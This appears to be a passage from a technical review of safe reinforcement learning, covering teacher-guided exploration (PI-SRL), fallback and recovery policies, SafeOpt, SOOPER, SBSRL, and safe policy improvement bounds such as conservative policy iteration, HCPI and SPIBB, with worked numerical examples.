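García and Fernández informally tested the obvious way to fill the list, which is to let the teacher fly and store everything. They recorded 100 helicopter flights of 6,000 steps each, or 600,000 cases, but an agent that always used the nearest case crashed continually.

They blame compounding error, which starts here with the small difference between the stored action and what the teacher would have done in the agent's exact state. Once the helicopter reaches a state the teacher never visited, the nearest stored case is far away but still supplies an action, which may be quite wrong. More flights by the same teacher mostly add cases where there are already many.

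PI-SRL therefore starts with an empty list of cases and lets the agent and the teacher share control of the flight. The agent uses its stored action in a known state, but when the state is unknown, the teacher acts and the agent stores the state with the teacher's action as a new case. The agent's small errors take it to the edge of the states it knows, where it collects a new demonstration. DAgger works in a similar way. If the list grows too long, the agent deletes the cases it uses least.

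The helicopter needed a list of at most 49,735 cases, about a twelfth of the number that had failed. The copy lost about 85,000 points per flight, compared with 78,000 for the teacher, and didn't crash. In the car parking and pole-balancing tasks, the teacher had almost nothing left to do after about 50 trials, with no failures along the way.

Storing everything worked in two of the four tasks. It parked a car about as well as PI-SRL's copy did, and in a business simulator it earned 3.98 million euros per episode to the copy's 4.02 million. It failed at hovering and, in most cases, at balancing a pole on a cart, where small errors have more time to grow because an episode lasts 10,000 steps, compared with 52 in the business simulator.

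### Exploring from what is known

The agent's copy of the teacher's behavior is only as good as the teacher, so a second stage tries to improve it. The agent first estimates the value of each stored state by averaging the returns that followed it. It then performs the task again, adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the stored action in known states. If this leads to an unknown state, the teacher takes over until the agent is back in a known one.

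The agent learns from an episode only if its total reward falls no more than 5% short of the best so far. If the best flight lost 13,940 points, for example, only flights that lost less than 14,637 count. For each known state in a good episode, the agent computes the one-step error, δ = r + γV(x′) − V(x). If δ is positive, the action turned out better than expected, so the agent replaces the stored action with it and raises the value estimate. If δ is negative, nothing changes. The agent also adds the episode's unknown states to its list, together with the teacher's actions, so the known region grows.

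These rules protect the policy from bad episodes, but they also discard information about crashes. Suppose a new action improves nine flights and causes a crash in the tenth. The agent learns only from the first nine, so the action can replace a safer one. García and Fernández say this form of updating can be understood as risk-seeking.

The noise σ sets how much risk the agent takes. The recommended procedure is to start with a very small σ and increase it until the policy is good enough or the damage is too high. On a real machine, this means damaging equipment to find the limit.

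### Results in four tasks

García and Fernández compared PI-SRL with two methods that had the same prior knowledge. One was the evolutionary method of Martín H. and de Lope, with the same teacher among its initial policies. The other was based on Geibel and Wysotzki's work and started from PI-SRL's copy of the teacher. It maximised ξV − ρ, the value times a weight ξ minus the risk, so a larger ξ gave risk less relative weight. All the tasks were simulated, and the averages come from ten runs. Noise levels can't be compared between tasks because the actions have different scales.

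| Task | With less noise | At the noise level with the highest reward | Evolutionary method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car, 500 trials | σ = 0.0009: no collisions, slight improvement | σ = 0.09: 78.8 collisions on average | Similar final reward, more collisions |
| Balancing a pole, 12,000 trials | σ = 0.0000009: fewer failures, lower reward | σ = 0.00009: 243 failures in the learning curves shown | Most failures of any method |
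| Hovering, 5,000 flights | σ = 0.0009: no crashes, about 36,000 points lost per flight | σ = 0.009: a few crashes, about 15,100 points lost per flight | About 14,300 points lost per flight, many more crashes |
| Running a company, 100 episodes | σ = 9: no bankruptcies, lower profit | σ = 90: few bankruptcies | Most bankruptcies of any method |

Raising the noise tenfold above the best level made things worse in every task, with more failures and less reward.

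The most impressive result is from the hovering task at σ = 0.0009, where the agent didn't crash once in 50,000 simulated flights and still lost less than half as many points as its teacher. An agent can evidently improve a lot on a poor but safe teacher without damage. However, the highest rewards always came with some failures, and in the parking task the car hit something on about one trial in six.

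The method based on Geibel and Wysotzki's risk function must fail repeatedly to learn what is dangerous. When it gave most weight to safety, it crashed much less after about 3,000 helicopter flights, because by then it had crashed often enough to estimate the risk. In the business simulator, too few bankruptcies occurred for it to learn the risk at all. PI-SRL's distance threshold, by contrast, works from the first flight.

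Learning can also move an agent towards danger or away from it. In pole balancing, the reward is highest when the pole is upright and the cart is in the middle of the track, so better policies stay further from failure. The runs at the best noise level had 126 failures in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the next 8,000, so the failure rate fell by about half. In car parking, by contrast, the agent earns more by arriving sooner, and it first found a shorter route that passed closer to the obstacle.

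Two further experiments started with helicopter policies that crashed. When the initial policy crashed occasionally, PI-SRL still learned a near-optimal policy, but with more crashes. When it crashed on nearly every flight, the search got stuck at a poor solution. The occasionally crashing policy lost about 91,700 points per flight on average, only 8% more than the policy that never crashed, so the return alone would not have shown that it was dangerous.

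In the other experiment, after the car had copied its teacher, the researchers tripled the random disturbance in its steering. The car then kept hitting the wall, even with σ set to zero. The known region was safe only under the conditions in which the agent had learned it.

### When help comes too late

In their later survey, García and Fernández criticise their own threshold because an agent that calls the teacher only once it is further than θ from every known state may call too late.

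The simulator describes the helicopter's orientation by three numbers that are zero when it is upright. A tilt of 30 degrees, the crash limit, changes one of them by only about 0.26. If the state variables enter the distance formula unscaled, a helicopter at that tilt can count as known, because 0.26 is below the threshold of 0.3. Its speed or position would usually differ as well and push the distance over the threshold, but the formula does not ensure this.

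García and Fernández responded with a second algorithm, PR-SRL, in which the risk rises gradually with distance. The survey describes an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of following the teacher's advice at each step. On an invented curve, for example, the teacher might act on 5% of steps at a distance of 0.7θ, on half of them at θ and on 95% at 1.3θ. The teacher then starts helping before the agent reaches θ, but the agent still acts for itself half of the time at θ, where PI-SRL would be about to hand over completely. In *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, they limit the method to tasks with reasonably smooth dynamics and a state space in which straight-line distance makes sense.

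Even with a gradual curve, distance from past experience is a poor guide to whether the teacher can still prevent a crash. A helicopter that can slow its descent by at most 2 metres per second every second needs at least v²/4 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. If the fallback policy takes over at a height of 5 metres, it can prevent a crash only if the helicopter is descending at less than about 4.5 metres per second.

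If the helicopter is descending at 4 metres per second, the fallback needs 4 metres to stop it and does so one metre above the ground. At 6 metres per second it needs 9 metres, so the helicopter hits the ground at 4 metres per second. Even the most skilled fallback could not have prevented this crash, because it was already unavoidable at the handover. A half-second delay would also cause a crash in the slower descent, since the helicopter would fall another 2 metres before it began to brake.

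It also matters whether the safety check tests the current state or the action that the learner is about to take. Suppose the helicopter is 5 metres up and descending at 4 metres per second. A check on the current state would let the learner go ahead, because the fallback could still save the helicopter. But if the learner then accelerates downwards at 1 metre per second squared for half a second, the helicopter will be 2.9 metres up and descending at 4.5 metres per second, and it will need 5.1 metres to stop.

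A fallback policy protects the learner only if it can recover from every state in which it takes over, under real wind and delays. A safety check must test the learner's next action before the machine carries it out, and the fallback must stay in control until the danger is over. PI-SRL requires less of its teacher, whose actions in unknown states need only be safer than random ones. In the 2009 helicopter competition, the Amsterdam team blamed its crash on a fallback that was too weak, although the warning had come early enough. A person who takes over from a robot, as in HIL-SERL, must meet the same conditions as a fallback policy and also needs time to react.

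### The objection to neural networks

The survey lists this line of work as model-free rather than policy search. The label is debatable because PI-SRL randomly alters stored actions and keeps the ones that do better, which fits García and Fernández's definition of policy search. It uses value estimates to choose them, but so do many policy search algorithms.

The distinction matters because they object that it is "almost impossible" to build safe exploration into a neural network policy. A list of cases records which states the agent has visited, but a network trained only on tilts of up to 5 degrees will also output control settings for a tilt of 40 degrees, with no sign that this tilt is outside its training data.

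A learner whose policy is a neural network can still get information about which states are familiar or dangerous from outside the network's weights. For example, an engineer could keep a separate list of visited states and apply PI-SRL's threshold to it. The Amsterdam team's 2009 entry had already combined evolved networks with a fallback policy. García and Fernández object in their article that defining which states are dangerous takes a lot of prior knowledge about the task.

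A stochastic policy network also does reveal one useful thing, namely how likely it is to take each action. *SPoRt* (2025) uses a "maximum policy ratio" to bound the probability that a new policy violates a safety property, without a model of the environment. The basic reason such a ratio is informative takes only a few lines. Suppose the new policy never makes any action more than k times as likely as a trusted policy does. No sequence of T actions can then become more than kᵀ times as likely, so

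risk of the new policy ≤ kᵀ × risk of the trusted policy

With k = 1.01 and T = 100, the factor is 2.7, so a risk of one in a thousand rises to at most 2.7 in a thousand. But over a helicopter flight of 6,000 steps, the factor is so large that this simple bound is useless. For long flights, the learner needs some other source of information about danger.

### Widening a set of safe settings

SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, treats the policy as a black box. It tries different parameter settings and measures how well each one performs. It needs a minimum acceptable performance and at least one setting known to be safe, called a safe seed.

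After each test, SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process to the results to estimate a likely range for the performance of each untried setting. It treats a setting as safe if even the low end of its range is acceptable. Among the safe settings, it considers those that might be the best and those that might reveal more safe settings. It then tests the one whose performance is most uncertain.

In an invented example, performance changes by at most 1 for each unit a policy parameter moves, and the minimum safe performance is 0.2. The agent tests a setting of 1.0 and finds performance of at least 0.7. That is 0.5 above the minimum, so every setting up to 1.5 must be safe. The agent then tries 1.4 and finds at least 0.5, which extends the safe range to 1.7. Each step relies on the assumed limit of 1. If performance could really fall by 3 per unit, the result at 1.4 might have been −0.5, and the agent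 would have tested a dangerous policy that it had classed as safe.

Irreversible damage often involves such a sudden drop. In the earlier motor example, the reward for a fixed speed falls from 2 to −10 at the point where the motor breaks, which exceeds any finite limit on the slope. SafeOpt would need to monitor something that gets worse before the motor breaks, such as its temperature. The algorithm also can't cross a dangerous region to reach a better setting on the other side, so the safe seed limits how good the final policy can be.

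SafeOpt is policy search in the strict sense. It can be applied to the parameters of a simple controller or a neural network, but the number of parameters matters. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) credit this kind of optimisation with real successes, including tuning robot controllers, but say that it is limited to a few parameters. It also typically judges a policy by its overall score and ignores the sequence of states within an episode, so it offers no point for a fallback to take over. SafeOpt therefore answers the objection for small controllers but not for networks with thousands of weights.

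### Learning when to hand over

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains separate networks for the task and for safety. The task policy is trained only to maximise reward, and the recovery policy only to avoid constraint violations, such as hitting a wall. A third network, the safety critic, estimates how dangerous an action is, and that estimate determines which policy acts.

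The critic learns from the equation

Q(x, a) = c + (1 − c)γ E[Q(x′, a′)]

where c is 1 if the state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. At every step, the task policy proposes an action. If the critic's estimate for it is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The check thus applies to the proposed action and not just to the current state, as the falling helicopter required.

Both the critic and the recovery policy start from recorded data that include violations but don't have to show the task being done successfully. People can collect the data under supervision, for instance by steering a robot into a wall in a controlled way, or the robot may have gathered them during other tasks. The agent can therefore learn what a crash is before it starts exploring, provided that people can tolerate a few violations in advance. That is easy with a robot in a maze but may not be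 with a full-sized helicopter.

If the task policy proposes a left turn but the recovery policy takes over and brakes, the agent observes the result of braking. Training on that experience unchanged would teach the task policy nothing about the left turn, which it might keep proposing. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the outcome as if the proposed action had caused it. The task policy then learns that turning left there leads to a stop, and learns to do something more rewarding instead.

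The Recovery RL paper compared its method with five earlier ones in six simulated tasks, including steering by camera images and pulling out a block without toppling those around it. A surgical research robot also had to avoid an obstacle using images from an overhead camera. Recovery RL traded violations against successes 2 to 20 times as efficiently as the next best method in simulation, and 3 times as efficiently on the real robot. Because these are ratios, a method can do very well on them and still have violations. If one method has 50 violations per 100 successes and another has 10, the second is five times as efficient, but ten violations would be far too many if each one destroyed a helicopter.

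The protection works if the critic is right and the recovery policy reduces the danger. Neither is certain when the networks are learned and the dynamics are unknown. Thananjeyan and colleagues say Recovery RL would have theoretical properties similar to those of earlier work with proven guarantees, but only under that work's additional assumptions, such as known dynamics.

The discount factor γ also affects how early the warning comes. With γ = 0.9, a crash certain to happen in 30 steps under the combined policy has a value of 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04. If the threshold is 0.1, the task policy stays in control until the crash is 21 steps away. A recovery that needs 25 steps would then come too late, even with a perfectly accurate critic. With γ = 1, this delay would disappear.

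Recovery RL refutes the claim that safe exploration is almost impossible to add to a network, since it doesn't need the task policy to be interpretable. But the critic is also a network, and it will give a confident estimate for a state unlike any in its data, so part of the original objection applies to the critic instead of the policy. To deal with this, an agent needs some measure of its own uncertainty.

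### Asking what the fallback would cost

SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, begins with a safe but cautious prior policy obtained from recorded data or a simulator. It then learns a model of the environment that estimates its own uncertainty. Each action can incur a cost, and the expected discounted total cost in an episode must stay within a budget d.

Before each action aₜ, the algorithm checks whether

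cost so far + γᵗ Q(xₜ, aₜ) < d

Here Q is a cautious estimate of the cost if the agent takes this action and then follows the prior policy, with a penalty added wherever the model is uncertain. If the sum is below d, the learner may act. Otherwise, the prior policy acts.

For example, ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already used 4. The model predicts that taking the learner's action and then following the prior policy will use another 3, and the penalty for uncertainty is 4. The total of 11 exceeds the budget, so the prior policy acts. After more episodes, the agent knows this part of the environment better and the penalty falls to 2. The total is now 9, so the learner may try its action. This check directly addresses late handovers because it estimates what would happen if the prior policy took over just after the action.

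The learner does most of its practice inside the model, where mistakes do no harm. A practice episode ends as soon as the check would hand control to the prior policy, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would have collected. This encourages behaviour that is both safe and better than the prior policy. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages the learner to gather data that will let it act more freely later.

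Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a chosen high probability, every episode during learning satisfies the constraint, and that the agent's performance approaches the best possible. The proof makes four demands:

- The random disturbances follow a normal distribution.
- The dynamics, rewards and costs are smooth, with known limits on how fast they change.
- The model is calibrated, so the true dynamics lie within its stated range of uncertainty.
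- The prior policy satisfies the constraint under every model that is plausible at the start.

The experiments covered five simulated tasks in which the prior policy had learned under slightly wrong dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the budget in all five, and no other method that stayed within the budget performed clearly better. A cartpole task with camera images and a navigation task with a prior policy trained on 2 million recorded steps gave similar results. The researchers then trained a remote-controlled race car, controlled 60 times per second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions, the car stayed within its budget throughout and ended with about twice the reward of the prior policy.

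The race car experiment is better evidence for a risky domain than most robot experiments, because the researchers measured the safety cost on the real machine during learning. Its relevance to irreversible damage is limited in two ways. First, the constraint applies to the expected cost, so an episode can exceed the budget as long as others stay well below it. Wendl and colleagues leave to future work constraints that must hold with high probability in particular states. Second, the practical version estimates its uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks, and nobody has proved that this estimate is calibrated. If all the networks are wrong in the same way, the penalty will be too small where the agent needs it.

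### Testing a policy in many models

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on SOOPER, argue in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such penalties often make an agent too cautious and that exploration bonuses need careful tuning. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws multiple complete models of the environment, all consistent with the data so far. It then looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy a slightly tightened constraint in every model.

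Suppose the cost budget is 10 and five sampled models predict costs of 3, 4, 4, 6 and 11 for a policy. SBSRL rejects the policy because 11 exceeds the budget, even though the average is 5.6. As data accumulate, the sampled models become more alike. If the data rule out the model that predicted 11, SBSRL can use the policy.

SBSRL also handles exploration differently, by requiring each episode to provide a certain amount of information about the environment. If the policy with the highest reward already does so, the agent uses it. Otherwise, the agent has to choose a more informative policy that is still safe in all the models.

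The guarantee depends on at least one of the sampled models being close to the truth. A policy that is safe in all of them is then safe in that one, and the tightened constraint covers the small remaining difference. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ of drawing such a model, it is enough to draw

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

models, where n is the number of state variables, B limits how far the truth can lie from the initial model, and φ grows as the required closeness gets stricter. With δ = 0.05 and both B and φ set to 1 for illustration, three state variables require about 270 models. The twelve state variables of the helicopter require about 200 million.

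Vignola and colleagues call this a conservative worst-case figure and report that far fewer models are enough in practice. They tested a version based on Gaussian processes, which matches the theory, and a version that uses several neural networks for larger problems. They report safe learning in simulation and on a real robot. As with SOOPER, though, the proof doesn't cover the version that scales to large problems, so the evidence for that version's safety comes from experiments.

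SBSRL protects the learner only through its choice of policy before an episode begins, so the policy has to be safe under every sampled model from start to finish. It has no fallback that takes over during the episode. This avoids late handovers, but nothing intervenes if the real environment differs from all the samples.

The theory behind both SOOPER and SBSRL also requires a policy that is safe before learning begins. In SBSRL, this policy must satisfy the constraint with a margin under every initially plausible model. Vignola and colleagues explain that nobody can certify a policy as safe without prior knowledge of the dynamics. An unfamiliar machine may not meet this requirement, as the Amsterdam team found when it varied its simulated helicopter.

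## When can a new policy be guaranteed to do no worse than the old one?

Many machines already run on a policy that works tolerably well, and *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Simão, 2023) points out that their owners would be hard to convince to switch if the new policy might perform much worse. Mistakes can also last a long time in fields such as crop management and clinical tests, where it can take years to see how a treatment turned out, as *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* notes. In these settings, the existing policy serves as the baseline policy, and the learner has to show in advance that its own policy will earn about as much reward as the baseline, or more.

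A learner can guarantee that a new policy does no worse than the old one by changing the policy in small steps, by testing the new policy on records of past flights, or by changing only the decisions for which it has plenty of data.

### The performance difference lemma

In 2002 Sham Kakade and John Langford compared policies with a simple identity, the performance difference lemma. Write J(π) for the expected return of the old policy π, and A^π(x, a) for the advantage of an action over the old policy's average behaviour. Then for any new policy π′,

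J(π′) − J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ A^π(xₜ, aₜ)]

where the average runs over flights of the new policy. If each of the new policy's actions is worth 0.1 more than the old policy's average and γ is 0.99, for example, the new policy gains 0.1 × 100 = 10.

The proof uses the fact that A^π(xₜ, aₜ) equals, on average, rₜ + γV^π(xₜ₊₁) − V^π(xₜ). In the discounted sum over a flight, every V^π except the starting state's appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The sum is therefore the flight's return minus V^π(x₀), and averaging over flights gives J(π′) − J(π).

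This average is hard to estimate because it is taken over the new policy's flights, which have not been flown yet. As in TRPO, the learner can only average the advantages over the states that the old policy visited, and the new policy may take the helicopter to different ones.

### How small is a small step?

Kakade and Langford's method, conservative policy iteration, limits this error by mixing. At each step the new policy follows a candidate policy with probability α and the old policy otherwise. Let g be the candidate's average advantage over the states the old policy visits, and ε the largest size of its average advantage in any state. Then

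J(new) − J(old) ≥ αg/(1 − γ) − 2α²εγ/(1 − γ)²

The term before the minus sign is the gain predicted from the old data, and the term after it is a penalty for the change in visited states. After t steps, the chance that the candidate has acted at least once is at most αt. The helicopter can be somewhere the old policy would not have taken it only if the candidate has acted, and in that case the prediction for that step is wrong by at most 2αε. Adding up γᵗ × αt × 2αε over all t gives the penalty.

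The gain grows with α and the penalty with α², so a small enough step always improves the policy if g is positive, though that step can be tiny. With γ = 0.99, g = 0.1 and ε = 1, the bound is 10α − 19,800α², which is highest at α = 1/3,960. At that α, the candidate would make only one or two of the decisions in a flight of 6,000 steps. The guaranteed gain is about 0.0013, whereas the estimate from the old data is a gain of 10 for switching to the candidate completely. With γ = 0.9, the best α is eleven times as large.

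The bound is so cautious because it allows for the worst behaviour in every unfamiliar state. This has some justification for a helicopter, where an unfamiliar state may be a dive. But ε includes errors in states near a crash, and nobody can measure it from flights that avoided those states. Conservative policy iteration also needs more access to the system than most machines allow. It assumes that the learner can restart the system at will from a chosen distribution of states, as Laroche and colleagues explain in their paper on baseline bootstrapping.

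The bound behind TRPO replaces the mixing probability with the KL divergence between the two policies, taken in the state where it is largest:

J(new) ≥ predicted J(new) − 4εγ/(1 − γ)² × max KL

Here ε is the largest absolute advantage. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 the multiplier is 39,600, so a divergence of 0.01 gives a penalty of 396. By the performance difference lemma, no policy could gain more than 100, so the bound cannot guarantee that the new policy is no worse. In practice, TRPO limits the average divergence, which provides no such guarantee.

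Matteo Papini, Matteo Pirotta and Marcello Restelli take another route in their work on safe policy gradients. For many common policies, including normally distributed ones, they show how to calculate a limit L on the curvature of J from the range of rewards, the exploration noise and the discount factor. A gradient step of size α then raises the return by at least

α‖∇J‖² − (L/2)α²‖∇J‖²

which is positive for any α below 2/L. In the earlier motor example, the curvature never exceeds about 12.1, so every step size below 0.165 is an improvement. The step size of 3 that took the motor from almost no crashes to 98% is far outside this range.

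That calculation assumes an exact gradient. Papini and colleagues also choose the number of trials per update so that the estimated gradient is accurate enough for the improvement to hold with high probability. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so when the gradient falls from 1 to 0.1 near the top of the curve, the learner needs about 100 times as many trials to be equally sure of the gradient's direction. A search with this guarantee therefore slows down as it approaches its goal, and on a real machine every trial carries the current policy's risk.

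### Testing a candidate on old flights

Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh proposed a different safeguard in 2015, called High Confidence Policy Improvement. The learner can use any method to produce a candidate policy. It then estimates the candidate's return from flights of the old policy and deploys the candidate only if a lower confidence bound on that return exceeds a chosen standard, such as the old policy's return. Otherwise, the old policy stays in place.

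The estimate uses importance sampling, which gives more weight to flights that the candidate would have been more likely to produce:

Ĵ = (1/n) Σᵢ Rᵢ Πₜ π_new(aₜ | xₜ)/π_old(aₜ | xₜ)

The ratio for a whole flight contains only action probabilities, because the physics is the same under both policies and cancels. So the method needs no model and works with continuous states, and its estimate is exactly right on average, provided that the old policy sometimes takes every action the candidate might take.

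But it can be extremely erratic. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, while the candidate picks one of them 60% of the time. Each step multiplies the flight's weight by 1.2 or 0.8. The weights still average 1, but after 100 steps a typical flight has a weight of about 0.13 and the variance of the weights is about 50. If every flight returns about 1, the learner needs roughly 5,000 flights to estimate the candidate's return with a standard error of 0.1. After 1,000 steps the variance is about 10¹⁷, so practically every recorded flight has almost no weight, and the estimate depends on flights that are almost certainly missing from the data. Laroche and colleagues cite a result that the amount of data such methods need grows exponentially with the length of the task.

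A confidence bound based on a concentration inequality is reliable for any bounded returns but needs a lot of data. Bounds based on Student's t-test or statistical bootstrapping need less data, but their stated confidence is only approximate, and they are least reliable when a few flights carry most of the weight.

If the learner tries a thousand candidate policies and tests the best one on the same flights it used to choose it, that policy will look better than it is. Thomas and colleagues therefore use one part of the data to find a candidate and another to test it. *SNPL* (2025) adds random noise when it narrows down the candidates, so that the choice depends less on chance patterns in the data. It then corrects the confidence bounds for the selection bias that remains. If no candidate has all its lower bounds above zero, it returns the baseline policy.

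Thomas and colleagues tested their method on a small grid world, on the mountain car task, where a car with a weak engine must rock its way out of a valley, and on a digital marketing problem based on real data. A bad marketing policy loses clicks, and none of the three tests involved physical damage. The chosen confidence level applies to each deployment separately. If each of ten successive updates has an independent 5% chance of being worse than the standard, the chance that at least one is worse is about 40%.

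### Keeping the baseline where data are thin

A single rarely tried action can spoil a plan that is otherwise well supported by the data. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB, therefore handles each action separately. The learner counts how often each action occurs in each state in the recorded data. If the count is no higher than a threshold N, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the baseline did. The learner is free to divide the remaining probability among the actions above the threshold, and gives all of it to the one with the highest estimated value.

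In the following state, which is invented, the threshold is 5.

| Action | Count | Estimated value | Baseline policy | Greedy learner | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 9 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Third | 3 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

A greedy learner always takes the third action because it gave three good results. SPIBB keeps that action's probability at 0.1 and gives the remaining 0.9 to the second action. If the estimates for the first two actions are right, this gains 0.9 × 1.4 − (0.6 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.4) = 0.24 over the baseline. The third action's value doesn't affect this gain, because SPIBB and the baseline take it equally often. If it were worth −10, the greedy learner would earn −10, while SPIBB would still earn 0.24 more than the baseline.

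The full algorithm repeats this step across all states. It builds a model from the recorded transitions and starts from the baseline policy. It then evaluates the current policy in the model and updates it under the constraint, repeating until the policy stops changing. SPIBB is policy search only in the broad sense, because it derives each update from value estimates.

"Bootstrapping" in SPIBB's name has a similar meaning to bootstrapping a helicopter's learner from an autopilot, since in both cases an existing policy supplies knowledge that the learner lacks. But the autopilot loses its influence as the search moves on, whereas SPIBB returns to the baseline's probabilities at every update. SPIBB also differs from using a fallback policy that takes over in danger, because it relies on the baseline where data are scarce.

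SPIBB can only improve on a baseline that varies its actions, because a policy that always takes the same action in a given state provides data on only one action per state. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, therefore made the policy they designed for a simulated boat act at random on 10% of steps. On a risky machine, somebody has to accept the danger of those random actions before SPIBB can be used.

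### What SPIBB guarantees

SPIBB's main theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return falls short of the baseline's by no more than

ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) √((2/N) log(2|X||A|2^|X|/δ)) − (estimated gain)

V_max is the largest possible size of the expected return, |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and the estimated gain is the improvement the learner sees in its own model. SPIBB can change only decisions whose counts exceed N, and the proof treats these as well estimated. It treats every other decision as identical to the baseline's. The proof also requires the baseline policy to have collected the data.

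Scholl and colleagues applied the theorem to their boating task, which has 25 states and 5 actions. The boat receives more reward the closer it floats to a waterfall, and if it goes over, it starts again upstream. Returns lie between 0 and 80. They found that guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 8 would require each action in each state to occur more than 1.8 million times before SPIBB could change it. With less data, SPIBB returns the baseline. For δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2.1 million; their figure corresponds to δ = 0.95.

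In practice, researchers choose N by trial and error. SPIBB did best in the boating task with N = 7, but at that value the formula allows a shortfall of more than 4,000, about fifty times the largest possible return. The evidence that SPIBB is safe at usable values of N therefore comes from experiments.

Laroche and colleagues tested it on a 5 × 5 grid in which the agent moves in the chosen direction 75% of the time. Their baseline policy had an expected return of 0.4, and the best possible was 0.6. They generated 100,000 datasets, trained a policy on each with every method, and measured the average return over all policies and over the worst 1%. An ordinary learner that treats its model as correct beat the baseline on average but produced disastrous policies fairly often, even with large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data,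 and the learner's estimates for them were wrong.

High Confidence Policy Improvement was nearly safe in this test but fell well short of the best policy. Another method, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely tried actions, did very well on average at one setting of the penalty. With a slightly smaller penalty it behaved like the ordinary learner, and with a slightly larger one the agent stayed where the data were densest and ignored the goal. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline in almost every case, except at low thresholds with only ten recorded episodes.

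In a further test on randomly generated tasks with 50 states, when the baseline was only a little better than random, the ordinary learner improved on it safely and SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. When the baseline was nearly optimal, only the SPIBB methods avoided doing substantially worse than it in the worst 1% of runs. The second case is more relevant to a machine that already has a competent autopilot.

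SPIBB-DQN, a version that uses a neural network, flew the toy helicopter whose motor melts if it goes too fast. Exact counts are useless when no state occurs twice, so SPIBB-DQN gives nearby states partial counts based on their distance. With 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps, an ordinary deep value-based learner did worse than the baseline on average, and the worst tenth of its runs scored as badly as possible. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on average at thresholds of 1 or more, and in the worst tenth of runs at thresholds of 8 or more. The theorem doesn't cover approximate counts or neural networks.

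In the grid and random tasks, the "worst 1%" refers to policies learned from unlucky datasets, each scored by its expected return, rather than to the worst flights of a given policy. A learner could therefore do well on this measure even if all its policies crash occasionally.

### A proof that failed

SPIBB's rule is abrupt, since the fifth trial of an action may change nothing and the sixth may free it completely. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) introduced a gentler version, Soft-SPIBB. It assigns each action an uncertainty e(x, a), which shrinks with the square root of the count, and lets the policy change by any amount that satisfies

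Σₐ e(x, a) |π_new(a | x) − π_old(a | x)| ≤ b

in every state, where b is a budget. A well-tried action can change a lot and a rare one only a little.

Scholl and colleagues showed that the published safety proof for Soft-SPIBB doesn't hold. The proof assumes that the uncertainty of the next action is, on average, less than 1/γ times that of the present one, where γ is the discount factor. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, each of them has about half as many visits as the state before, so its uncertainty is about 1.4 times as high. For γ = 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of only 1.05. In randomly generated tasks, they found no combination of baseline and dataset that met the assumption throughout for any discount factor above 0.6.

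Their corrected algorithm adds a condition. In every state, the new policy must also score at least as well as the old one according to Q̂, the average return that actually followed each action in the data:

Σₐ Q̂(x, a) π_new(a | x) ≥ Σₐ Q̂(x, a) π_old(a | x)

The performance difference lemma then completes the proof. The measured advantages can't be negative, so any loss comes from errors in Q̂, and the budget limits that loss to b × G_max/(1 − γ), where G_max is the largest size of the return. The proof also assumes that the returns used for each estimate are independent, but successive stretches of one long boat trip are not independent.

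In the boating task, a budget of 0.01 gives a maximum loss of 0.01 × 40/0.05 = 8. The baseline's return was 29.5, so the guaranteed return was 21.5. The worst 1% of the learned policies averaged well above the guarantee, at 29.6 with 5,000 recorded steps and 32.1 with a million. But even with a million steps, this was an improvement of less than 3 over the baseline, while the best possible policy returned 43.1. A sharper statistical bound, which accounts for how much the returns vary, raised the million-step figure to 35.4.

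The most successful SPIBB methods often lacked proofs. SPIBB has an unproven variant that may lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. Scholl and colleagues gave Soft-SPIBB the same freedom, and the resulting method performed best of the SPIBB family in both of their tasks. The worked example shows why this freedom helps. If the three trials of the third action had gone badly, the proven version would still have had to take it 10% of the time.

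### Tighter bounds and more information

SPIBB needs so much data largely because of the term 2^|X| in its theorem, which allows for an action that might lead to any state. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this term by breaking each outcome into yes-or-no questions. If an action leads to A, B or C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first question is whether it leads to A. If it doesn't, the second is whether it leads to B, which has probability 0.6. The learner then only has to estimate the probability of a yes to each question. This conversion is needed only to prove a better bound for the same algorithm, so nobody has to carry it out in practice.

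The table shows how many times each action must occur in each state, calculated from the formulas in *More for Less* for four actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and a maximum loss of 0.1.

| States | SPIBB's original bound | Bound from yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 million | 15 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million |
| 1,000 | 900 million | 27 million |

The new data requirement hardly grows with the size of the task. But Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that even their tightest bound needs over 10 million samples per action at 100 states, which is infeasible. To test the bound, they chose a practical threshold for SPIBB, calculated the loss it formally allows, and found the lower threshold that gives the same guarantee under their bound. With the lower threshold, SPIBB began to improve on the baseline in the 5 × 5 grid with about half as much data.

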